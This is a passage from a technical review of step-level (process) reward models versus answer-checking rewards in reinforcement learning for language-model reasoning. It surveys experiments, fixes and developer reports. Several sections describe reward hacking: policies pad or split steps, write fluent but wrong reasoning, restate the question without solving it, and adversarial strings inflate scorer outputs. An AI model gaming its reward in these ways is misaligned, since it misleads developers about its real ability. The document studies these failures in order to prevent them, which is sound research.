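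Tiwari and colleagues also tested the scorers without training a policy, by searching for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the small Skywork PRM, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems outside the search. The 7B Skywork PRM's scores barely changed, and the Qwen PRM's fell. Yet the Qwen PRM was the one that gave a perfect reward to an empty sentence, so resistance to this kind of attack is weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train against. A simpler test, pairing solutions with unrelated questions, was more informative. The Skywork PRM's scores typically dropped by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's hardly changed.

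The paper concludes that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion fits the Skywork run better than the Qwen run, where the policy could earn reward by avoiding mistakes without making progress.

Other teams report similar failures:

- *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without reference answers. With the PURE team's PRM as the reward, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20 and reached zero around step 40. Two versions of ReasonFlux-PRM also led to collapse within 30 to 40 steps.
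- *PAPO* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a score for its reasoning alone. After 1,000 steps it solved 2.4% of OlympiadBench problems, and on hard problems it wrote two to three times as much as a model trained on outcomes, often drifting into filler.
- *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a PRM trained with step labels to one trained without them. Policies exploited both, though the unsupervised one lasted much longer. One policy eventually wrote a single step and stopped.

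### Keeping the answer check in charge

A step reward is less dangerous if it can't make a wrong solution worth more than a right one. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, an extended abstract for the AAMAS conference, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often this condition fails. They took about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from a public dataset that labels each line +1 or −1, and scored each solution by adding its labels to the reward for its answer. About three in ten of the top-scoring solutions were wrong, because long, plausible reasoning can collect enough positive labels to outweigh a wrong answer.

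One of the two repairs subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its step scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.175, 0.175, 0.175 and −0.525. These sum to zero, so only the final answer affects the total reward, but the faulty step still gets less than the others. The other repair adjusts the step rewards just enough to keep wrong solutions below right ones. Both repairs removed all the misrankings in the dataset.

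Delta removed only some of them, and 13.5% of all solutions were wrong but had the best total for their question. That result depends on how the rewards are weighted. Gao and colleagues made a correct answer worth 5, while a wrong solution could get at most 1 from Delta, so in their setup a wrong solution couldn't outrank a right one. Forbes and colleagues also trained no policy. They proved that the repairs leave the best possible policy unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or find it sooner than with answer checking alone.

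*VeriGate* goes further and uses the PRM only when all eight sampled solutions to a problem are wrong, where GRPO would get no signal. If the answer check finds at least one right and at least one wrong solution, training is ordinary GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, all eight solutions were wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems before training and still for 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. The next table gives that policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks after different kinds of training.

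| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checking, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checking, Dr. GRPO (a variant that corrects a bias) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step PRM scores, always | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step PRM scores, only if all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than how the scores are used. It turns both PRM rewards from harmful to helpful, while assigning credit step by step adds only about a point. The full method gained 3.0 points over GRPO with this policy and 1.6 with a seven-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, in which one extra AIME problem counts as a 50% gain for the larger model. The smaller policy gained only 1.2 points over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM.

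The gate also leaves some room for padding solutions with extra steps. When it opens, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the group's average. In a wrong solution with four steps each scored 0.9, the first step's sum is 3.6, compared with 1.8 if there are only two such steps. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all these sums together has no effect, but adding steps to a solution changes them unequally.

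Other methods instead use step scores only to compare correct solutions. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search images, multiplies the process score by the answer check, so every wrong attempt gets zero. *H$^2$R* (2026) gives correct solutions a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on their process score, and gives wrong solutions zero. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it reached 45.65% accuracy, compared with 39.13% when wrong solutions could also earn process rewards. Without the restriction, 34.2% of wrong responses had a high process score. The repair in *PAPO* also compares reasoning only among correct solutions.

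Such methods stop a policy from being rewarded for wrong solutions that look plausible, but they don't help with problems the policy never solves. *VeriGate* does, but it has to rely on PRM scores where they are least reliable. Its own measurements show that the scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500 and much less well on harder problem sets.

Another option is to use the PRM early and then drop it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30, because the agents went on gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On three of four types of task, the agents scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 they scored with outcome rewards alone.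 On the fourth, they improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050.

### Rewarding the sound part of a failed solution

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to locate the first error in a wrong solution, which is the task ProcessBench tests. A correct solution receives a reward of 1 as usual. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error receive 0.5 and the rest receive 0.

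Suppose a policy writes one right solution and three wrong ones, each sound for the first third of its tokens. Each token earns 1 in the right solution, 0.5 in the sound part of a wrong solution, and 0 after the error. The wrong solutions then average 0.17 each, and the group average is 0.375. Subtracting that average gives the right solution an advantage of 0.625, the sound openings 0.125, and everything after the errors −0.375. Checking only the final answers would give the sound openings −0.25. If all four solutions are wrong, the sound parts still get a positive advantage, so the policy can learn from problems it never solves.

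Failed solutions often contain usable steps. In 3,000 wrong solutions from training, the PRM marked at least one step as correct in 88%, and the sound opening made up 34% of the steps on average. The team also had a trained policy continue from the sound openings of its failed solutions to 2025 AIME problems. It solved eight problems on which 32 ordinary attempts had failed. The comparison is uneven because the policy got 32 new attempts from each opening, but it suggests that some failures come from a late mistake rather than a hopeless approach.

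The first version still led to reward hacking. The policy numbered its own steps and learned to split a large faulty step into many small ones. Most of these came before the error, so they earned a reward. The repair gives no reward for the last part of the correct text, a stretch as long as the problem statement. Solutions then had far fewer steps, and accuracy improved.

Using only the first error also makes the PRM's mistakes easier to tolerate. If the PRM places that error too early, it just withholds some reward, and it rewards a faulty step only when it places the error too late. On ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, Qwen's 7B PRM picked the right step 63.2% of the time, an earlier one 25.0% and a later one 7.3%, and otherwise found no error.

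The method beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on the average of eight benchmarks with all three policies. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the step scores and combining the result with the answer check, as Zou and colleagues had done with ReasonFlux-PRM. In this test, this approach scored 1.4 to 3.1 points below GRPO with every policy.

### How far "inevitably" holds

DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is "inevitable" is close to true when a fixed PRM is the only reward. Cheng and colleagues use the same word for this case, and the later experiments mostly support it. One possible exception is a seven-billion-parameter policy that *VeriGate* trained for 800 steps on PRM scores alone, which finished only one point below GRPO. But *VeriGate* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the policy may not have changed enough to exploit the PRM.

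When an answer check limits the step scores, "inevitably" is too strong for the evidence so far. The tests are small, however:

| Method | Largest policy | Length of training | Gain over answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | 7B | Five passes through the data (1.5B) | 0.9 points on MATH (1.5B) |
| PURE with a tenth of the answers | 7B | 500 to 1,000 steps | 2.7 to 5.0 points |
| *VeriGate* | 7B | 800 steps (7B), 900 steps (1.5B) | 1.6 points (7B), 3.0 points (1.5B) |
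| Reward for the sound prefix | 8B | Five passes through about 8,000 problems | 1.4 points (8B) |

DeepSeek trained a model of 671 billion parameters for thousands of updates. Hacking can start late, as it did with normalized scores between the second and fifth passes and with PURE at step 270, so a run that shows no hacking for several hundred steps may still show it within several thousand. A larger policy might also find a scorer's weaknesses faster, or it might fail on fewer problems and need the PRM less. These experiments can't show which. They also all keep the PRM fixed, whereas other methods update it along with the policy.

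Even a step reward that nobody can hack may not be worth the extra computation, which was DeepSeek's other objection. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Monte Carlo step rewards. Training with these rewards did better than ordinary GRPO per update. But the completions used to estimate the rewards took up 91% of all generated tokens, and accuracy was 14.3 points lower than GRPO's for the same number of tokens and 7.8 points lower for the same training time. A learned PRM needs much less computation because it only reads the solutions, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs made each update only about a tenth slower. Another result from the 2026 paper is harder to dismiss. The gains from step rewards came early in training, and ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them with double the initial learning rate.

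## Step rewards computed from outcome labels

Because step labels are expensive and a policy can learn to exploit a fixed PRM, several groups since 2024 have instead computed step rewards from checks of the final answer. Some derive step scores from a model trained on whole solutions, and others measure how much each step changes the chance of success. These methods are better at dividing the outcome reward among steps than at testing whether a step is sound.

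### Implicit process rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, changed the form of an outcome reward model so that it also provides step scores. An ordinary ORM often has an extra output layer that produces the score. Theirs calculates the score of a solution $y$ from the probabilities that two language models assign to it:

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

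Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed language model, $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, which the team set to 0.05. The only labels are whether final answers were right. One training method treats the score as a prediction of that label. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of solutions and trains the model to score the right one above the wrong one.

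A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens. The score therefore splits into one share per step:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Suppose training has made the first step of a solution 1.5 times as likely, the second 0.2 times and the third 1.2 times:

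| Step | Ratio of probabilities | Share of the score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.080 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.009 | −0.051 |

The second step gets most of the blame, although nobody labeled it. Yuan and colleagues call such a model an implicit PRM. They prove that the running total $q_t$ after step $t$ is a kind of forecast of the final score:

$$q_t = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

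The average is over all the reference model's possible continuations from step $t$. For each complete solution, $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which factors into a ratio for the first $t$ steps and a ratio for the rest. Averaging the second ratio over these continuations cancels its denominator and leaves the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all continuations, which is 1. Only the ratio for the first $t$ steps remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is the running total.

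The running total is an exponential average of the outcome reward, which gives much more weight to the best continuations, so the paper is too generous in calling it an exact expectation. If half the continuations would score 0 and half −1, the running total is −0.03, while the ordinary average is −0.5. At this setting of $\beta$, the running total behaves more like a hard Monte Carlo label than a soft one. The identity also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own final score, but not that either is correct.

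The team trained its implicit PRMs on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. It then tested them on MATH-500 by having them choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three policies. It also used the same training data to train PRMs with *Math-Shepherd* labels and with the confidence-based labels of Lu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (single sample) | 39.1% |
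| Confidence-based step labels | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8% |
| *Math-Shepherd* step labels | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, predicting the label | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |

The label-predicting version of the implicit PRM did slightly better than the *Math-Shepherd* scorer, which took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. But an off-the-shelf model with no reward training achieved more than half of the implicit PRM's gain over a single sample. The label-predicting version also did worse than majority voting unless the team combined the two.

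Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels in a second round of training didn't improve average accuracy, which went from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them. Best-of-N is also a poor test of whether a scorer has learned to find errors.

### PRIME and updating the scorer during training

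An implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning with answer checking already produces for every solution. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) uses these labels to keep the PRM up to date. Its method, PRIME, is unrelated to the answer-checker benchmark of the same name.

According to the model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the policy and the PRM start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes solutions, and the PRM and an answer checker score them. The PRM then trains on these solutions with the checker's results as labels, and the policy trains with both sets of scores as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that PRIME uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

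Updating the PRM should limit reward hacking. If the policy starts using a phrase that raises the scores of wrong solutions, the checker labels those solutions as wrong, and the next update lowers the phrase's score. A fixed PRM would keep rewarding it. Splitting a step in two doesn't create extra reward, because the two halves share the original score. However, updates can only correct exploits that lead to wrong answers, because a solution full of irrelevant text is still labeled "correct" if it ends correctly.

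PRIME improved average results by 15.1% over its fine-tuned starting model on several reasoning benchmarks. That figure includes whatever answer checking alone would have achieved, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the step rewards. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison with outcome-only training. In its tests, the released PRIME model averaged 50.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, and a model the team had trained with GRPO and answer checking averaged 51.2%. The PRIME model scored higher on three of the four, but on the 2024 AIME it scored 15.0% and the GRPO model scored 30.0%. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

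Implicit PRMs have done badly at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two related models, EurusPRM Stage 1 and Stage 2, on ProcessBench. The models had F1 scores of 31.3 and 31.2, level with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and 25 points below the PRM trained on human labels. They also had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy of the eleven PRMs compared, at 61.6% and 62.0%, more than four points below majority voting. These were fixed models scoring another team's policy, so PRIME's scorer may do better on the solutions it is continually retrained on. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating an implicit score as a reliable judgment of whether a step is correct.

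Later work has tried to improve on this. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) aims to keep the updates efficient while making the scores reflect the quality of each step more accurately. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the log-ratio to whole actions and trains on pairs of attempts. Using pairs suits tasks where one attempt is better than another but neither is simply right or wrong, which PRIME doesn't cover.

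### Progress under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success. They measure this chance under a second policy $\mu$, which they call the prover:

$$A^\mu_h = V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the problem plus everything written before step $h$, and $V^\mu$ is the probability that the prover reaches the right answer from there. The progress term is added to the reward for the final answer.

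The prover has to differ from the policy under training. Rewarding the policy's own progress would lead to the same average update as the outcome reward alone, because reinforcement learning already weights steps by how much they improve the policy's expected result. The prover also can't be too strong or too weak. Suppose a step raises the policy's success rate from 0.2 to 0.4, a signal of 0.2. If the prover is the best of four tries by the same policy, its success rate rises from 0.59 to 0.87, and the signal grows to 0.28. With the best of 32 tries, the rate is already 0.999 before the step, so the signal almost vanishes. The signal is also close to zero if the prover nearly always fails.

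The team trained a model to predict the prover's progress and used it in reinforcement learning on Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both policies scored more than seven points higher than policies trained the same way with only the outcome reward, and they needed five to six times fewer samples. The paper names this baseline after ORMs, but its formula for the baseline uses answer matching. If the experiment followed the formula, this is one of the larger reported gains over a rule-checked outcome reward. The sample count doesn't include the completions needed to train the progress model.

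The 2-billion-parameter starting model was the best prover for both policies, even though they soon surpassed it. In another experiment, the team based the reward on the strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate. The policies learned to rephrase the question and never solve it, since a strong prover can succeed from a restated problem as easily as from the original.

### Fresh completions and the probability of the answer

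*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of each step by sampling instead of using a learned step scorer. From each step of a training solution, the current policy finishes the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers is the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. This is Monte Carlo labeling with the policy as the completer, repeated throughout training so that the estimates stay current.

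With nine completions and a true value of 0.5, an estimate is typically off by about 0.17. These errors are unbiased and average out over many updates, unlike those of PPO's critic. When the team gave the critic five possible next steps, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of the training. The team also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so a single advantage for a whole solution spreads credit over many steps that made little difference.

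VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and other baselines on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* instead found that Monte Carlo step rewards did worse for the same training time. The baselines may explain part of the disagreement, because GRPO has no critic to train and is harder to beat on time than PPO. The Monte Carlo completions would also take much more compute for solutions of 23,000 tokens.

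GRPO-VPS avoids the completions. Wang and colleagues divide each solution into segments at points where the policy is uncertain about the next token. After each segment, they append the reference answer and read off the probability $C_k$ that the policy assigns to it. The advantage of segment $k$ in solution $i$ is

$$\tilde{A}^i_k = A^i + \alpha\,(C_k - C_{k-1})$$

where $A^i$ is the solution's reward minus the group average and $\alpha = 1.2$. In a wrong solution with $A^i = -0.25$, a segment that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4 gets an advantage of +0.11, so training encourages it despite the failure. This takes one extra pass over each solution.

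| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| GRPO with a Skywork PRM | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 52.3% |

Solutions were also 11% to 14% shorter than with GRPO. The accuracy gains are less certain, since about four-fifths of the smaller model's net gain comes from AMC23, which has 40 problems. The larger model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on OlympiadBench.

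$C_k$ is the chance of giving the right answer immediately, which can differ from the chance of reaching it eventually. A lucky guess raises $C_k$ at once, but a good plan may leave it unchanged.

### When step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 describes a safe way to add intermediate rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. In text generation, a state is the problem plus the text so far. Then add to each step the reward

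$$F(s_h, s_{h+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. Any policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the additions over a whole solution come to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. The start is the same for every solution to a problem. If the potential is also zero at every ending, all solutions receive the same total addition, and their ranking can't change.

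The theorem also assumes that a step receives credit for all later rewards, as in standard reinforcement learning. The methods meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Method | Potential | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, PRIME | Running total of the log-ratio | No, because the potential at the end is a learned score |
| Progress rewards | Prover's chance of success | Yes for exact, fully summed rewards, but not for the update the team used |
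| VinePPO | None | Not needed, because the reward doesn't change |
| GRPO-VPS | Probability of the reference answer | No, because the final probability varies and each segment gets only its own change |

PRIME in effect adds a second, learned outcome reward, and it relies on the answer checker and on updates to the learned reward to keep that reward accurate. Progress rewards stay closer to the true outcome. Over a whole solution, they add up to the true outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success, which is the same for every solution to the problem. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so their update can favor a step that helps the prover over one that would help the policy more.

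The method may be useful because it breaks the theorem's condition. If each step received all the later shaping rewards, they would add up to $-\Phi(s_h)$, which depends only on the text before the step. Shaping that fully satisfies the theorem therefore acts as a baseline in this kind of training, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the average update.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) provides such a guarantee without using potentials. It rewards actions typical of successful attempts and untypical of failed ones, and proves that the best policy under this reward is also best under the outcome reward.

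### Whether outcome labels contain enough information

An outcome label seems to contain much less information than a label on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it is nearly as good for learning. They start with a fixed set of $n$ attempts, each with only its total reward, and fit step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. For any policy $\pi$, the fitted rewards then predict its true average reward $J(\pi)$ with an error of at most about

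$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did. Known methods for learning from step rewards also depend on $C$, so using outcome labels instead worsens the bound by at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$.

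Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within the observed attempts, with one step rated too high and a later one too low, but not under a new policy. The proof rules this out using states that many attempts share. If many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow from it, the errors must cancel in nearly every combination, so they also cancel when a new policy mixes the beginnings and endings differently.

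Language models lack such shared states, because each state contains the whole text so far and two different beginnings therefore never lead to the same one. In discussing DPO, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that coverage of single actions then essentially reduces to coverage of complete texts. If a policy is twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to write each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution. The comparison between outcome and process labels still holds, but the guarantees for both may be too weak to be informative.

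The theorem also doesn't cover data that the policy collects as it improves, which is the kind of data R1-Zero learned from. It concerns the number of attempts needed, not the computation, so it doesn't show whether step rewards speed up training. It defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If the outcome is answer correctness, a human label that marks a faulty step in a solution with the right answer doesn't fit this definition.

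The paper also supports progress rewards by showing that using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy, whereas using its values can lead to a much worse one. Values add up over a solution, so a policy can get more reward by staying in promising positions, much as it can by padding a solution when a PRM's step scores are summed.

### Process supervision or credit assignment

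*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies implicit PRMs as a type of PRM, which is reasonable if a PRM is any model that scores steps. If process supervision means telling a model which steps are sound, none of these methods provides it. Suppose two solutions to the rectangle problem both reach the right answer, 10, but one contains two errors that cancel out. An answer check gives both the same label, so PRIME trains its scorer to rate both highly. In VinePPO, the first error loses credit if it lowers the chance of success, but the second error gains credit for restoring it.

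A scorer trained on outcomes can learn to recognize sound steps, as DeepMind's ORM did on grade-school problems. The EurusPRM results suggest that outcome training doesn't reliably teach this on harder problems. Progress rewards add information from a second policy, but that information is about how to reach the answer, not whether the reasoning is valid.

These methods are therefore better described as credit assignment for outcome rewards. Their gains are evidence that assigning a single advantage to a whole solution wastes information, which is a weakness of GRPO, not of checking final answers. The gains don't show that human or judge labels on steps would improve training, and the methods give a policy no more incentive to avoid trace errors than training on the final answer does.

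## Whether outcome rewards won at scale

"Won" could mean that developers of large models adopted outcome rewards, or that these rewards work better than step rewards. Technical reports show what several companies adopted. Determining which works better requires experiments that change only the reward, and those have stayed small.

### What developers have reported

Feng and colleagues list several reasoning models from early 2025 that reached top results without process-level supervision. They include DeepSeek-R1, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced that January.

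Four later reports describe more varied rewards: *Kimi K2* (Moonshot, 2025), *GLM-5* (Zhipu, 2026), *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026).

| Model | Reasoning, coding and agent tasks | Tasks that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Verifiable rewards | The model rates its own outputs against a rubric |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models or evaluation systems (reasoning) | Rules, ORMs and generative reward models |
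| MiniMax-M2, May 2026 | Task performance, speed, and behavior at each step (agents) | User feedback (role-play) |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | Rules and test cases | A generative reward model guided by rubrics |

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a generative reward model is a language model that scores an output by writing an assessment of it, often with reasons. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as the judge and trains it in both roles with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, which only output a number. Zhipu kept them for general tasks, although its researchers consider them more susceptible to reward hacking than generative ones.

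Learned rewards were still used at scale, but neither Zhipu's account of its reasoning training nor DeepSeek's account of its specialist training mentions a learned model that scores each step for correctness.

MiniMax does report step-level rewards. Its agents can take thousands of actions and write up to 192,000 tokens in one attempt, and its researchers consider outcome rewards insufficient for assigning credit over that length. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) likewise calls outcome-only rewards too coarse for long tasks. The reward for action $t$ in MiniMax's system is

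$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The process term penalizes mixed languages and badly formatted tool calls, and it rewards "well-structured" reasoning steps. A program can detect a malformed tool call. MiniMax doesn't define "well-structured" or describe a scorer that checks whether a step is true, so this is a step reward but not evidence for a PRM in the usual sense.

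Each action gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, minus a baseline. If an agent makes three tool calls, the second incurs a 0.2 penalty for bad formatting, and the task succeeds for a reward of 1, the sums are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The second call's penalty therefore also lowers the first call's credit. Rewards for well-structured steps could also add up and encourage padding, as summed PRM scores do, though the speed reward discourages this. MiniMax's description of these rewards includes no comparison with a run that lacks them.

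### Detailed feedback from other sources

Zhipu and DeepSeek both give their models feedback on every token near the end of training, through on-policy distillation. The model under training, the student, writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the text. In GLM-5's version, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

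If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. An implicit PRM also calculates a log-ratio between two language models, but here the ratio compares the student with a model that already has the desired skill.

Zhipu uses this method to recover skills that the model lost between training stages. To merge more than ten specialist models into one, DeepSeek uses a version that compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The specialists learned from the rewards in the table above. The final model gets much denser feedback than one number per solution, but that feedback doesn't establish whether a step is correct. A teacher can assign a low probability to a correct step merely because it would have worded the step differently.

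Developers also use judgments about parts of a solution to prepare training data. For supervised fine-tuning on coding and agent tasks, Zhipu keeps faulty segments in the text but leaves them out of the loss, so the model learns to write the correction without learning to write the error. This requires finding the faulty segments first. MiniMax scores reasoning traces against a rubric before admitting them to its training data. A wrong judgment at this stage puts a bad example in the dataset, but the policy can't keep adapting to the judge as it can during reinforcement learning.

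### How far the reports reach

The journalist 许 (2026) writes in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and a 47-page technical report in July 2026, but did not release all of its training data, reward models and training pipeline. Outsiders can therefore run the model without being able to inspect everything that scored it during training.

All four companies are Chinese and publish model weights, so their reports are poor evidence about the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's announcement of o1 described reinforcement learning on the chain of thought without naming the reward. Feng and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among models whose abilities come from "pure RL training", but they cite a 2023 page introducing Claude, which can't document the training of a model released in 2025.

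The companies' choices are also not independent tests of the alternatives. Zhipu and DeepSeek both use GRPO, which DeepSeek had already shown to work with answer checking. A company can adopt a method that has been shown to work without first comparing it with a PRM.

### Reasoning models as judges of steps

In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng and colleagues asked whether training on outcomes also teaches a model to judge reasoning. They prompted several reasoning models to find the first error in each ProcessBench solution and compared them with trained PRMs. The distilled models in the table are smaller Qwen models trained on R1's outputs.

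| Judge | What it produces | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7B | A score per step | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | A score per step | 78.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Written analysis | 53.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | Written analysis | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Written analysis | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Written analysis | 83.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both beat the best PRM without training on step labels for this task. But they also write a long analysis before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. At seven billion parameters, the trained PRM beats the distilled reasoning model by 20 points.

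Models judged solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it solved and 69% of solutions to problems it didn't. The 69% suggests that it does more than compare a solution with its own correct answer. Feng and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that solving and judging are intrinsically linked, but hard problems may just make both tasks harder. On the MATH problems alone, the link was not statistically significant for QwQ-32B.

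Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a training run. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model to solve problems, tested its ability to find errors during training, and saw both skills improve. On GSM8K and MATH, the F1 score for finding errors rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, faster than problem-solving accuracy did. Some of this early gain may come from learning to follow instructions, which a base model does poorly. Still, the run shows that a policy can get better at finding errors without being rewarded for it.

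### Reranking the solutions of strong models

Feng and colleagues also used Qwen's 72B PRM to choose among 8, 16, 32 or 64 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and CNMO24, a Chinese mathematics competition. In 24 comparisons with majority voting, the PRM tied 17, lost five and won two. Each win or loss amounts to about one problem. The results are therefore closer to a tie, although they write in the abstract that PRMs do worse than majority voting on such models.

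The 2025 AIME is the most informative case because voting left room for improvement. With 64 samples, both policies produced at least one right solution to 93.3% of the problems, while voting chose the right answer to 76.7%. A perfect scorer would have added five correct answers over voting on the 30 problems, but the PRM added none.

When each reasoning model rated its own solutions instead, it beat voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the rest. The gains were again small, at one or two problems each, and the comparisons reuse the same problems.

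Self-assessment failed badly on some hard problems. A model can't detect a mistake that it repeats when judging its own solution. On one CNMO24 problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were correct. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64, of which ten were correct. Feng and colleagues take R1's higher precision, 26% against 4%, as a sign that stronger solvers assess themselves more reliably. But 19 of R1's 64 solutions, or 30%, were correct, so accepting solutions at random would have done slightly better. The same is true of QwQ-32B, which had three correct solutions, or 5%.

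### Training a step judge on outcomes

Outcome-trained scorers such as EurusPRM had been poor at finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) found that outcome labels work much better if the judge reasons in writing. Its method is called TIPS.

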